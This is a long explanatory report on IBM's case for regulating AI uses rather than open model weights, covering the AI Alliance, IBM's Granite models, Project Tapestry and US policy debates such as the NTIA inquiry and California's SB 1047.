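# IBM's case for open AI models and the AI Alliance

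## What open model weights are and where IBM stands

IBM argues that governments should regulate how people use artificial intelligence (AI) and leave developers free to publish their models. It has pressed this view since 2023, partly through the AI Alliance, which it launched with Meta that December (O'Brien, 2023). In an April statement, IBM (2026) called openness "a design requirement" for AI that has become critical infrastructure.

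Publishing a model mainly means publishing its weights. A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers in those calculations. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants, so the weights hold whatever the model has learned. They are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, a set of disclosures that IBM made to a Stanford University research centre, the final training run for one of IBM's small models took about 832,000 processor-hours, or about 95 years on a single chip. That model's eight billion weights, at two bytes each, fill 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

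### From closed models to open-source AI

A closed model's developer keeps the weights private and gives access only through its own service or chosen partners. One example is Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. People use it through a website, or their software sends it requests over an API (application programming interface). In November 2026 it ranked first in the Intelligence Index kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

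An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. One example is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as tied for the most capable model whose weights had already been released.

Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. It requires the weights, the code and enough information about the data for others to use, study, modify and share the model. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, goes further and includes the training data itself. Companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but with the weights alone, a researcher can test how a model behaves and cannot look up what data it was trained on.

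Many arrangements fall between these points. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages to find problems before widening access. It can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, or publish a basic model and keep the polished product built on it closed.

### What follows from publishing weights

The fullest official account of what changes when model weights are published is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. After a public inquiry that year, the NTIA recommended monitoring open weights without restricting them for the time being. The report covers "dual-use foundation models", a term from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI for large general models that could pose a serious risk to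 security, public health or safety. It identifies three consequences of releasing the weights, each with benefits and risks.

Anyone who has the weights can change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, and it takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. Speakers of a language that the developer neglected can use it to teach the model that language. Users can also shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation), remove parts of it, or merge several models into one, all without new data. But fine-tuning can remove safeguards just as well. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone with the weights can train the refusals away and share the altered copy. People can also get round a closed model's refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, or through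 the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. However, the developer of a closed model can still screen what users send and mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The NTIA found that such countermeasures do not work reliably on open weights.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can delete its own copy but not the copies users have downloaded. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. If a model later turns out to be good at something dangerous, its developer cannot withdraw it or cut off the people who misuse it. Permanence also appeals to businesses that build products on the model, because no supplier can retire the version they depend on or close their account. This loosens a few large developers' hold on the market,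 which the NTIA counted among the benefits of open weights.

Finally, users can run the model on their own hardware, or on machines they rent, without sending any data to the developer. That matters in healthcare and finance, where confidentiality rules are strict. IBM's *Granite 4.2*, the documentation for its current language models, shows how to run one on the reader's own machine with a few commands. The drawback is that the developer cannot see misuse, such as repeated requests for help with breaking into networks, which a company serving a closed model might notice. Authorities can send takedown requests to the commercial data centres where very large or heavily used models tend to run, but they have no similar option for a model that runs on a laptop.

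### Marginal risk

Most commenters to the NTIA accepted marginal risk as the test for releasing model weights. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing technology, including closed models, already allows. The test compares a situation in which a developer publishes a particular model's weights with one in which the weights stay private and everything else is the same. Suppose a fraudster writes convincing scam emails with an open-weight model. That tells us little about marginal risk until we know how well the same fraudster would have managed without the model.

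The result therefore depends heavily on what the second situation, the baseline, includes. In December 2023, an issue brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, included closed models and pre-existing technologies. The NTIA's baseline includes more. For a risk to count, it must be greater with public weights than with a comparable closed model, and greater than the risk from smaller AI models and ordinary tools such as search engines. For decisions about restricting future releases, it must also exceed the risk from weights already in circulation, which no rule can recall. The NTIA applies the same tests to benefits.

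Each strong release raises this baseline, so the next model of similar strength seems to add little risk. A series of releases could therefore each pass the test while the total danger grew considerably. The NTIA rejected the crudest version of the argument that another model adds little risk, writing that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. It also conceded that the evidence for withholding a set of weights may arrive only after their release, because researchers mostly study models that are already out.

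### Precision regulation

IBM called for regulating the uses of AI, rather than the technology itself, before the AI Alliance existed. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, given to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Montgomery (2023) asked Congress for "precision regulation", which means setting rules for particular uses of AI according to their risk. She compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane. The rules for desks and aeroplanes differ because the products have different purposes.

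The rules would be stricter for riskier uses, so a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face few, while a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job would face many. Government would define in advance which uses count as high-risk, based on how severe and how likely the harm could be. Montgomery gave two examples of uses that raise particular concern, law enforcement investigations and credit applications. For high-risk uses, companies would have to assess the effect on the public and test for bias, and whoever deployed the system would have to keep monitoring and retesting it. Consumers would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine.

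Montgomery did not discuss open weights, but her scheme clearly implies that publishing them would not in itself create any duties. A bank that screens loan applicants with a model would have the same duties whether it rented a closed model or downloaded an open one. The scheme would regulate developers in one respect, by requiring them to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data went into it. Montgomery also rejected a six-month pause in AI development, an idea then in circulation, and called regulating AI apart from its applications "a serious error".

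IBM has kept this position. In May 2026 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, made much the same argument in a Fox Business interview, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*. He said banking regulators never treated AI as a separate technology, and oversaw its use in payments or customer service as they would anything else. Regulators can find banks and police forces, so these examples apply less well to a stranger who downloads a model to misuse it.

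### IBM's Granite models

IBM now publishes its own models, called Granite. It announced the first two in September 2023, language models with 13 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), and offered them through watsonx, its commercial AI platform. These models were still closed when IBM helped launch the AI Alliance three months later. In May 2024, IBM put a set of Granite code-writing models on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its general language models followed with Granite 3.0 that October, in versions with two and eight billion parameters, as ITPro's *IBM just launched powerful new open source AI models* reported.

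Apache 2.0 is a long-established software licence that lets anyone use, alter, sell and pass on the work for any purpose, provided they keep the licence and copyright notices with it. In this respect IBM's licence for Granite matches its politics, since any limits on Granite's use have to come from the law.

IBM released its current language models, Granite 4.2, on 25 August 2026 in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes them as models for software agents, programs that use other tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They can work through a problem step by step before answering, and their training included a trillion tokens (fragments of text) of machine-written code. Granite Vision 5.0, a newer model with four billion parameters, reads documents and images. A quantised version needs about four gigabytes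 of graphics memory, which many home computers have, according to Local Model Watch's *「granite-vision-5.0-4b-GGUF」4Bの文書理解ビジョン言語モデル* (2026), a 2 December notice on a Japanese site that follows such releases.

Many users seem to run Granite locally. At the start of December, IBM's Hugging Face page for the family, *Granite 4.2 Language Models*, showed a total of about 829,000 downloads for the three versions in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, and about 128,000 for the three standard versions. These counts are a rough guide at best because they include automated traffic.

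All of these models are far behind the frontier. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both scored above 60 in November 2026. The best models with released weights had reached 32 in October. Artificial Analysis' *Granite 4.2 8B* gives IBM's middle-sized model a score of 5, compared with a median of 10 for open-weight models of similar size. The largest Granite scores only 5.5, and Opper's *Granite 4.2 30B* lists it at zero on two demanding coding tests.

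IBM is instead selling cheap, predictable work on routine business tasks such as sorting and summarising documents and extracting names and figures from them. The 8-billion-parameter model costs about four cents per task on the index, while Claude Opus 5.5, the leader in October, cost about ten dollars. The low scores also matter to the policy dispute. IBM's own releases are not the ones that worry people most, so when it defends the right to publish powerful weights, it is mostly defending other companies' models. The NTIA's definition of dual-use foundation models leaves out those with fewer than ten billion parameters, which excludes the two smaller Granite 4.2 models. The largest is big enough, but the definition also requires high performance at dangerous tasks, and nothing in its scores suggests that it meets that requirement.

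IBM discloses more about its training data than most developers do, but less than some descriptions suggest. In its answers to Stanford CRFM, which mainly concern the Granite 3 generation, IBM names the largest public datasets, the four organisations that license data to it, and the models that generated its synthetic data, and describes its filters for pirated, toxic and low-quality material. About 80 per cent of the non-code text is in English, and roughly 40 per cent of the documents deal with finance and business. Cox, IBM's vice-president for AI models, writes in *Open Source Wins* that Stanford's transparency index gave the company 95 per cent, 23 points more than the runner-up.

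That score measures disclosure rather than access. IBM earned a point on payments to data suppliers partly by explaining that one contract forbids it to reveal the terms. It earned another, for giving outsiders direct access to the data, by naming an auditor and its own subsidiary Red Hat. IBM does not give the training data to the general public, citing licensing restrictions, but people can look up where the public datasets are and download them. Red Hat has nonetheless written that IBM "released their specific training data" for the first Granite model. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* reports that IBM has also released the recipe for GneissWeb, its filtered collection of web pages, so that others can rebuild that part of the data.

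Kili Technology, a company that sells data services, found Granite 4.2 better documented than most open models and noted that IBM has released a dataset of its synthetic code. It also found the details scattered across several posts and papers, with the data mix for the main training phase described only in the write-up of the previous version. Granite therefore offers much more than open weights alone. Its data disclosure comes close to the standard for open-source AI, which requires information about the training data but not the data itself. However, an outsider still could not rebuild the models from what IBM has published.

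## The AI Alliance: founding, members and interests

IBM and Meta began talks about an alliance in August 2023, three months after Montgomery's Senate testimony, and launched it on 5 December with more than 50 other organisations. The AI Alliance's published list of founding members included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, start-ups such as Hugging Face and Stability AI, public bodies such as NASA and CERN, and many universities. IBM's subsidiary Red Hat joined as a separate member.

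OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic did not join, and neither did Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. ITPro highlighted two of these absences in its headline, *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) described the group as an apparent attempt to challenge the companies that dominated AI. Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research lab, told Weiss that the past year's debate had centred on "a very small number of institutions". Gil answered "You know who" when Weiss asked which ones.

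The launch statement set out six objectives. Members would develop safety tests and open models, write software for a wider range of AI chips, and support teaching and research. They would also hold events and inform policymakers about AI, including "precision regulation", IBM's term for its policy. The Alliance therefore had a political purpose close to IBM's from the start. The work on chip software had obvious appeal for founding members AMD, Intel and Cerebras, which all compete with Nvidia.

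Members did not have to publish their models' weights. IBM's Granite language models were still closed, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the Alliance's tools would help "whether models are shared openly or not".

By June 2026 the AI Alliance included more than 200 organisations in 29 countries. The similarly named Open Secure AI Alliance is a separate group that 37 companies launched in July 2026, just after an industry letter in favour of open weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

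### Projects

Much of the Alliance's work consists of small technical projects that one member leads and others join. Aitomatic, a Silicon Valley company that makes AI for industry, led the work on SemiKong, which the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page calls the first open-source language model for the semiconductor industry. Another project, Safety BAT, produced a public leaderboard of safety tests on Hugging Face, which the Alliance cited to the US government as evidence of its contribution to testing. Both projects produced something people can use, but their launches are little evidence of how many people do.

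The AI Alliance announced a far more ambitious project, Project Tapestry, in April 2026, when it also appointed Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, had left Meta to co-found a start-up, AMI Labs. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, he argues that open weights alone leave the important decisions with a few companies: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." Tapestry would pool data, computing power and staff from many countries to train an open model as capable as the best closed ones. Each participant could then build its own version and keep full control of it.

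The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, an account of a planning meeting in Paris in May, explains how the training would work. Every participant receives a copy of a shared base model, trains it further on data that stays on the participant's own machines, and sends back the changes to the weights. A central team reviews these changes, merges them into the base model and sends out the new version, and the cycle repeats. Christopher Nguyen, who runs Aitomatic and is Tapestry's chief architect, said this design should protect participants from having the model "yanked" from them after somebody else changes strategy.

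BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian AI developer, and Monash University in Australia took part in the first stage, along with Aitomatic, Stony Brook University and Flower Labs, a company that specialises in this kind of training. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the mobile operators' association GSMA joined for the second. People from Nvidia and from the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3 attended the Paris workshop, but the attendance list includes nobody from Meta.

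Tapestry reported its first results on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained shared models by exchanging only weights. The sites kept training when a partner lost its connection, but they had to exchange weights often. With total training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. Unequal hardware also caused trouble, which is awkward for a project meant to join rich and poor institutions. The Indian site had more processors and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates.

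A second experiment tried to adapt a model to a particular culture by training it further on text specific to that culture. This changed the model's answers to surveys about values without significantly changing its behaviour in open-ended use. The Alliance published the failure and made solving it a task for the next stage. Although the Alliance says no training data moved, someone who receives the weights may be able to recover some of it, because models can memorise passages of their training text.

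The Alliance plans to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and begin early deployments in the first half of 2027. It would attempt a frontier model in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if it finds enough data, computing power and money. So far Tapestry has tested a method on a small scale. If Tapestry succeeded, the Alliance would itself be publishing the weights of a powerful model, and the dispute over whether anyone should do so would apply to it directly.

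### A charity and a trade association

The Alliance was a loose coalition for its first year and a half. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profit organisations, a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code and a trade association under section 501(c)(6). A 501(c)(3) must serve charitable, educational or scientific purposes, and lobbying can make up only a limited part of its work. Its donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A 501(c)(6) promotes its members' common business interests and may lobby without limit. The Alliance's charity runs research and education and charges no fee, though it expects members to contribute staff time or other resources. The association handles advocacy and charges dues.

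The Alliance's website has used at least four names for the association, including "Open Source AI Association" and "AI Alliance Association". The AI Alliance's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the most formal of these documents, calls the two bodies AI Alliance Community, Inc. and AI Alliance Innovation Association. The 2025 announcement called the charity "registered", but a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page at the end of November 2026 said the tax authority was still considering its application.

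IBM and Meta were supposed to lead both boards together. The 2025 announcement named Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, as co-chair of each, "alongside a representative from Meta" whom it did not name. In April 2026 the Alliance's list of directors still gave Meta's seat on each board as "To be announced". By June the Alliance had removed both seats from the list.

IBM's position on the boards has also changed. In August the AI Alliance listed Annunziata as the charity's chairman and as the association's only director. By 29 November it no longer listed him, and the charity had five directors: Nguyen, LeCun, and the heads or senior staff of MLCommons, Common Crawl and the data company BrightQuery. It listed nobody for the association and gave no explanation. IBM was still involved in the work. The same page shows that Agata Ferretti, who leads the Alliance in Europe,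 works from IBM's Zurich laboratory.

In January 2026 the AI Alliance charged companies annual dues according to their size:

| Type of member | Annual dues |
|---|---|
| Anchor member, by invitation | $75,000 |
| 1,000 or more employees | $50,000 |
| 100 to 999 employees | $15,000 |
| Fewer than 100 employees | $1,250 |

It has since renamed the tiers platinum, gold, silver and start-up, without listing their prices. On its membership page, the AI Alliance warns of "a major threat" that regulation could block open-source models, and describes its opponents as well organised and well funded. The dues pay for a publicity campaign, policy papers and briefings for Congress and federal agencies during 2026 and 2027. The association also wants to write an AI policy framework modelled on the Clinton administration's 1997 plan for electronic commerce, which favoured industry leadership and minimal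 regulation. It had already campaigned against state AI safety bills in California and New York.

Dues could cover a modest lobbying operation but not the Alliance's larger plans. The two organisations hope to raise more than $100 million for open data, models and agents. Even if all 200 or so members paid the top rate, which most do not, dues would bring in about $15 million a year. Tapestry therefore depends on governments, sponsors and donated computing time.

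### Two founders with different ideas of openness

IBM and Meta both spoke of open AI in 2023, but they have released their models on different terms. IBM's Granite models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which puts no limits on use. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, the family of open-weight models that made it the best-known American company in the field. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a Llama model came out need separate permission from Meta, which can refuse. The licence also forbids certain uses, and the terms for Llama 4 did not give companies based in the European Union the right to use the models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has said that Llama does not qualify.

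IBM wants the law to limit how people use AI, whereas Meta set some of those limits itself by contract and used other terms to keep its largest competitors from benefiting. The Alliance nevertheless counted Llama 2 among its members' "open models" at launch. Some time later, its policy group was still drafting a practical definition of an open model, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group*.

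IBM's David Cox has complained about models that are open in name only. That description could fit Llama, the model family from Meta, which co-founded the AI Alliance with IBM. It could also fit many other models, so it is unclear whether he meant Meta.

Meta has since moved further from IBM's position on open models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in the line that followed Llama, and kept its weights private, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Meta's seats on the Alliance's boards were empty that month. The timing suggests a connection, but neither company has linked the empty seats to the launch, and the association still lists Meta as a member. IBM moved in the opposite direction, from closed Granite models in 2023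 to open ones in 2024. The founders agreed that governments should leave room for open models, but disagreed about what an open model was and whether a company should publish its best one.

### IBM's commercial interest

IBM makes much of its money by helping other organisations use technology. Its consultants fit AI models into clients' systems, Red Hat sells supported versions of open-source software to run them on, and the watsonx platform has offered models from Meta and Mistral alongside IBM's own Granite models. Free model weights can increase demand for these products and services by leaving customers with more to spend on them. IBM took a similar approach with Linux, a free operating system in which it invested heavily from about 2000 while selling servers and services to go with it.

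IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has been fairly open about the strategy. SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026) reports his view that AI models keep overtaking one another and must become interchangeable, while value shifts to the platforms that connect and govern them. IBM sells such a platform, and its own models are far less capable than the leading ones. IBM would be in a weak position if a few closed developers controlled all the capable models, because they could raise prices or sell the same services to its clients.

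David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made a broader version of this criticism in *Open (For Business)* (2023), published a few months before the Alliance began. They argued that companies use "open" as a marketing and lobbying term for very different products, some of which reveal little beyond a set of weights. They accepted that openness can make AI easier to inspect, reuse and build on, but argued that it does not spread power widely, because training and running large models still takes data, labour and computing power that few companies have. They also said that companies use the word's appeal to seek lighter regulation, and that they benefit when outsiders improve their tools for free.

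Part of this argument applies well to the Alliance, which campaigns for "open source AI" while including models that fail the usual definition, and has set up a trade association to lobby on the subject. The argument applies less well to Granite, because IBM gives it an unrestricted licence and discloses a good deal about the training data. Tapestry is based on a similar diagnosis, since LeCun also says that downloadable weights do not change who holds power. Pooling data and computing power is a direct response to that problem, although it would not remove the companies' commercial motives.

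IBM's reply is that open and closed models should coexist, and its own business reflects this. In August 2026 IBM (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI, the company most often contrasted with the open camp. IBM is building GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, into the platform its consultants use, and the two companies will sell their services jointly. IBM is also setting up a dedicated OpenAI practice and training thousands of consultants and engineers for it. In November IBM (2026) followed with an AI agent platform developed with Microsoft, which had also stayed out of the Alliance.

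These deals let IBM earn fees whichever kind of model a client picks, which weakens the simplest form of the charge, that it defends open weights because it cannot make money without them. They do not rebut the subtler form, that IBM benefits from free alternatives because they help it get better terms when it resells other firms' models. Andy Baldwin, a senior vice-president at IBM Consulting, said in the OpenAI announcement that "the challenge is not access to AI technologies" but integrating them. He was talking about large companies that can afford to pay, but his remark is still in some tension with the Alliance's warnings that too few organisations control AI.

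IBM's commercial motive does not make its argument wrong. Closed developers have one too, since restrictions on open weights would remove some of their cheapest competitors, so dismissing arguments because of motive would mean dismissing both sides. Whether a developer should publish a given model's weights depends on the marginal risks and benefits. In 2024 the NTIA, which had no model to sell, also advised against restricting open weights for the time being.

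IBM's interests are a guide to which of its claims need checking. Anyone can read the Apache licence or download Granite, so claims about them depend little on IBM's word. Its forecasts of how regulation would affect start-ups and research are harder to verify, and IBM has reason to choose the gloomier ones. Support from university members may not be fully independent, since Gil told Weiss in 2023 that IBM had committed about $100 million to university AI research over five years. IBM also benefits from cheap models but would not bear most of the harm if a stranger misused one that another company released. It could be sincere and still give that harm too little weight.

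## IBM's argument to regulators: control uses, not weights

IBM published its case for open models on 5 December 2023, the day it launched the AI Alliance with Meta. Joshua New wrote the post for the IBM Policy Lab, and Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* reproduces the post's two recommendations. New asked governments to regulate "the application of AI, regardless of whether it is open or closed", and to reject a licensing regime, under which developers would need government permission before building or releasing certain models. New also wanted governments to support open development, for instance by having the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States share technical resources and encourage openly developed standards.

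IBM made the case at greater length in February 2025, after the Trump administration asked for advice on its planned AI Action Plan. IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) adds requests on exports, audits and state laws, but the core of the argument is the same:

1. The harm AI does depends on how people use it.
2. Rules on those uses can therefore manage the risk.
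3. Licences and limits on publishing weights would leave AI in the hands of a few firms.
4. Governments should therefore regulate uses, whether the model is open or closed.

### A hospital and a criminal

The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, its 2025 comments to experts advising the state, gives a good example of how harm depends on use. A model that leaves a dish out of its summary of a restaurant menu does little harm, but if the same model leaves a symptom out of its summary of a patient's record, a doctor may choose the wrong treatment. Because the weights are identical in both cases, a rule about weights would either burden the restaurant for no reason or fail to address the danger in the hospital.

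The hospital can also deal with the danger by testing the model on its own records, having doctors check the summaries and dropping the model if the summaries are poor. The developer of an open model may not know that the hospital has it. The Alliance warned that rules aimed at developers would force them to "micromanage" what others do with their models.

The hospital still needs the developer to tell it what went into the model and where it tends to fail. IBM accepts this. Its paper *What policymakers need to know about foundation models* asks for rules focused on deployers, the organisations that put AI to use, but puts transparency first among its four requests.

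Someone who downloads a model to commit a crime is a much harder case. Rules for deployers are designed for identifiable organisations with something to lose. A criminal ignores them, and if the model runs on a private computer, nobody else will notice. Criminal law still applies, but mostly after the harm is done and only if the police find the culprit. That may be tolerable for fraud, but it is much less so for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

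IBM's 2025 submission compares AI to any other tool that people can misuse and argues that "we do not regulate the underlying tools". That is broadly true of wrenches, Montgomery's example before the Senate, but American law controls some tools before anyone misuses them. People need a federal licence or permit to buy explosives, and laboratories must register before they can hold the most dangerous germs. IBM still needs to show that powerful models are more like wrenches than explosives, because the comparison alone does not establish this.

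The best reply on IBM's behalf is that governments can intervene at other points between the model and the harm. In its 2024 report, the NTIA suggested restricting physical materials if models helped people make dangerous objects, and improving email filters to catch machine-written scams. Limits on large models would also miss some harms. People already make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, using models well below the ten-billion-parameter threshold in the NTIA's definition. If other countries let developers publish powerful weights, the risk remains whatever the United States does.

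This reply is strongest when the criminal needs something besides the model, such as a chemical or a bank account, and weaker for hacking, where an attacker may need little more than a capable model and an internet connection. IBM concedes in its submission that new rules for foundation models "may be warranted at some point", but argues that an imprecise approach would do too much damage to justify risking untested solutions. On this reading, IBM's objection is partly about timing, which is easier to defend than a claim that governments should never control the technology. But IBM does not say how much evidence would justify new rules.

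### Licensing and the charge of regulatory capture

Licensing was under discussion when New wrote the post. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested it for the most capable models at the May 2023 Senate hearing where Montgomery also testified. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, responded that week with *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, which called the idea Altman's "regulatory moat" and predicted that compliance costs would hold back competitors.

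In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law that would require companies to get a licence to develop models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, or high-risk applications such as face recognition. Companies would also have to test models for potential harm before deployment and disclose problems after launch, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). Under the framework's text, which AGORA archived as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an independent oversight body would run the scheme. A year later Congress had not enacted it.

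Such a scheme could favour large firms because testing, record-keeping and lawyers take a bigger share of a small company's budget. A regulator might also reasonably require developers to watch for misuse or to withdraw a faulty model, and nobody can do either once the weights are public. A licence with those conditions would amount to a ban on publishing the weights, and companies that build on free models would have to rent closed ones. IBM made the same prediction in its 2025 submission, warning that a few firms would "hoard the benefits of innovation".

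Chris Padilla, who then led IBM's government affairs team, also questioned the motives of people who warned about open models. He told O'Brien in December 2023 that they were taking "a classic regulatory capture approach", in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage. He compared it to Microsoft's old resistance to open-source rivals of Windows and Office. Axios' *Exit interview with IBM's Chris Padilla* (2024) described IBM itself as one of the loudest voices in shaping regulation.

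Some supporters of licensing, such as the advocacy group the Center for AI Policy, had no models to sell. The group backed the senators' plan, arguing that nobody could predict which abilities future models would have. "Risk management cannot be optional", it wrote in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. It wanted the law to specify which systems needed a licence, using thresholds that the regulator would adjust as it learned more.

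Thresholds address part of IBM's objection, since a start-up that could never afford to train a frontier model would not need permission to build a small one. But the start-up would still suffer if the licence kept a larger company from publishing the model its product depends on. Thresholds also become outdated quickly. Many open-weight models are now more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, so a threshold set at GPT-4's level would cover far more developers than the senators had in mind. IBM's worry about entrenchment is therefore reasonable, but how far it applies depends on where the threshold is set and what the licence requires.

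### California's SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to restricting the release of powerful models when its legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that it applied to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power or fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million. Their developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did over $500 million of damage. They would also have to write and follow a safety plan. The bill did not create a licence, but according to a mid-2024 analysis for a California State Assembly committee, it would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm.

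Open-source developers objected strongly to a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, which is impossible once other people have copies. The committee's amendments exempted modified versions outside the developer's control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener believed such changes dealt with the open-source community's concerns. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still thought the bill would "shackle open-source development" and expected few people to build on a model that might stop working.

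It was harder to decide who should be responsible for a model that someone else had altered. Under the version before the committee, the original developer remained responsible unless the person who fine-tuned the model used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly a third of the bill's threshold for covering a new model. The committee's analysts doubted that any developer could guarantee safety on those terms. According to OpenAI, its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore make a published model dangerous at trivial cost, and the original developer would still be responsible.

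The later $10 million threshold still left the original developer responsible for cheaper fine-tuning, although the final bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. Wiener wanted developers to deal with risks at the source. If a model is that easy to make dangerous, a careful developer should consider this before releasing it, and a rule on uses gives the developer no reason to do so.

The AI Alliance had criticised the bill in May 2024 and supported a veto once it reached the governor. It predicted that SB 1047 would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and increase reliance on proprietary ones, but its short statement did not explain how. The Assembly analysis lists neither the Alliance nor IBM among the registered opponents. It does list the California Chamber of Commerce, which made almost the same argument as IBM, complaining that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed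 to its high-risk applications". OpenAI and Google also opposed SB 1047. Their opposition counts against Padilla's charge, because they would have had good reason to welcome safety rules that protected closed developers from competition.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. This was close to IBM's view, but Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

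A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It applies to open and closed models and does not forbid releasing weights. In its comments earlier that year, the Alliance had asked why California needed more AI rules when existing laws often applied. It also approvingly cited the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some rules unless they are among the most powerful. Such exemptions favor open models, whereas IBM's principle is that the same rules should apply to open and closed ones.

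### The NTIA inquiry

While California debated SB 1047, the federal government was considering whether to restrict weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of dual-use foundation models, and on what policy should follow. The department's NTIA opened the inquiry in February 2024, allowed 30 days for replies, and received 332 written comments.

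The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises IBM's comment in one sentence, saying that IBM recommended protecting open innovation because it would increase safety, make the country more competitive, and promote transparency and wider access to the technology. The summary is too short to show whether IBM was already making its 2025 arguments about exports and audits. But IBM's support for treating open and closed AI equally was already public. IBM's Alessandro Curioni wrote the World Economic Forum's *Why protecting an open AI ecosystem should be a cornerstone of technology* (2024) the month the inquiry opened. It recommended the same governance tools for both and gave one of IBM's own products as an example.

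The Alliance asked for independent research on how to measure marginal risk, the risk that publishing weights adds. It also wanted regulators to weigh the benefits of open models, and supported risk-management frameworks for developing them responsibly. Those frameworks concern how developers build models as well as how people use them, so they go a little beyond IBM's call to control uses. Outside the Alliance, Microsoft wanted a healthy open-source ecosystem, and Google praised open models for lowering barriers to entry and asked for a rigorous assessment of their benefits and risks. The Open Source Initiative promotes open source, so its selection is not a fair sample of the 332.

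The NTIA's report followed in July. It advised against restricting weights "at this time" and proposed that the government do three things:

- **Collect evidence.** The government would encourage audits and disclosure, and compel them where appropriate. Audits of closed models would matter most, because the abilities of the best closed models suggest what open ones will soon be able to do. Officials would also list specific risks, each with warning signs and a threshold for considering action.
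- **Evaluate it.** Officials would measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. They would also need better measures than size. Llama 3's version with 8 billion parameters had beaten Llama 2's 70-billion version on a number of tests.
- **Act on it.** If the marginal risks of publishing some class of weights substantially outweighed the benefits, the government could require a licence before release or allow access only through a hosted service. It could also act further downstream, for example by restricting dangerous materials.

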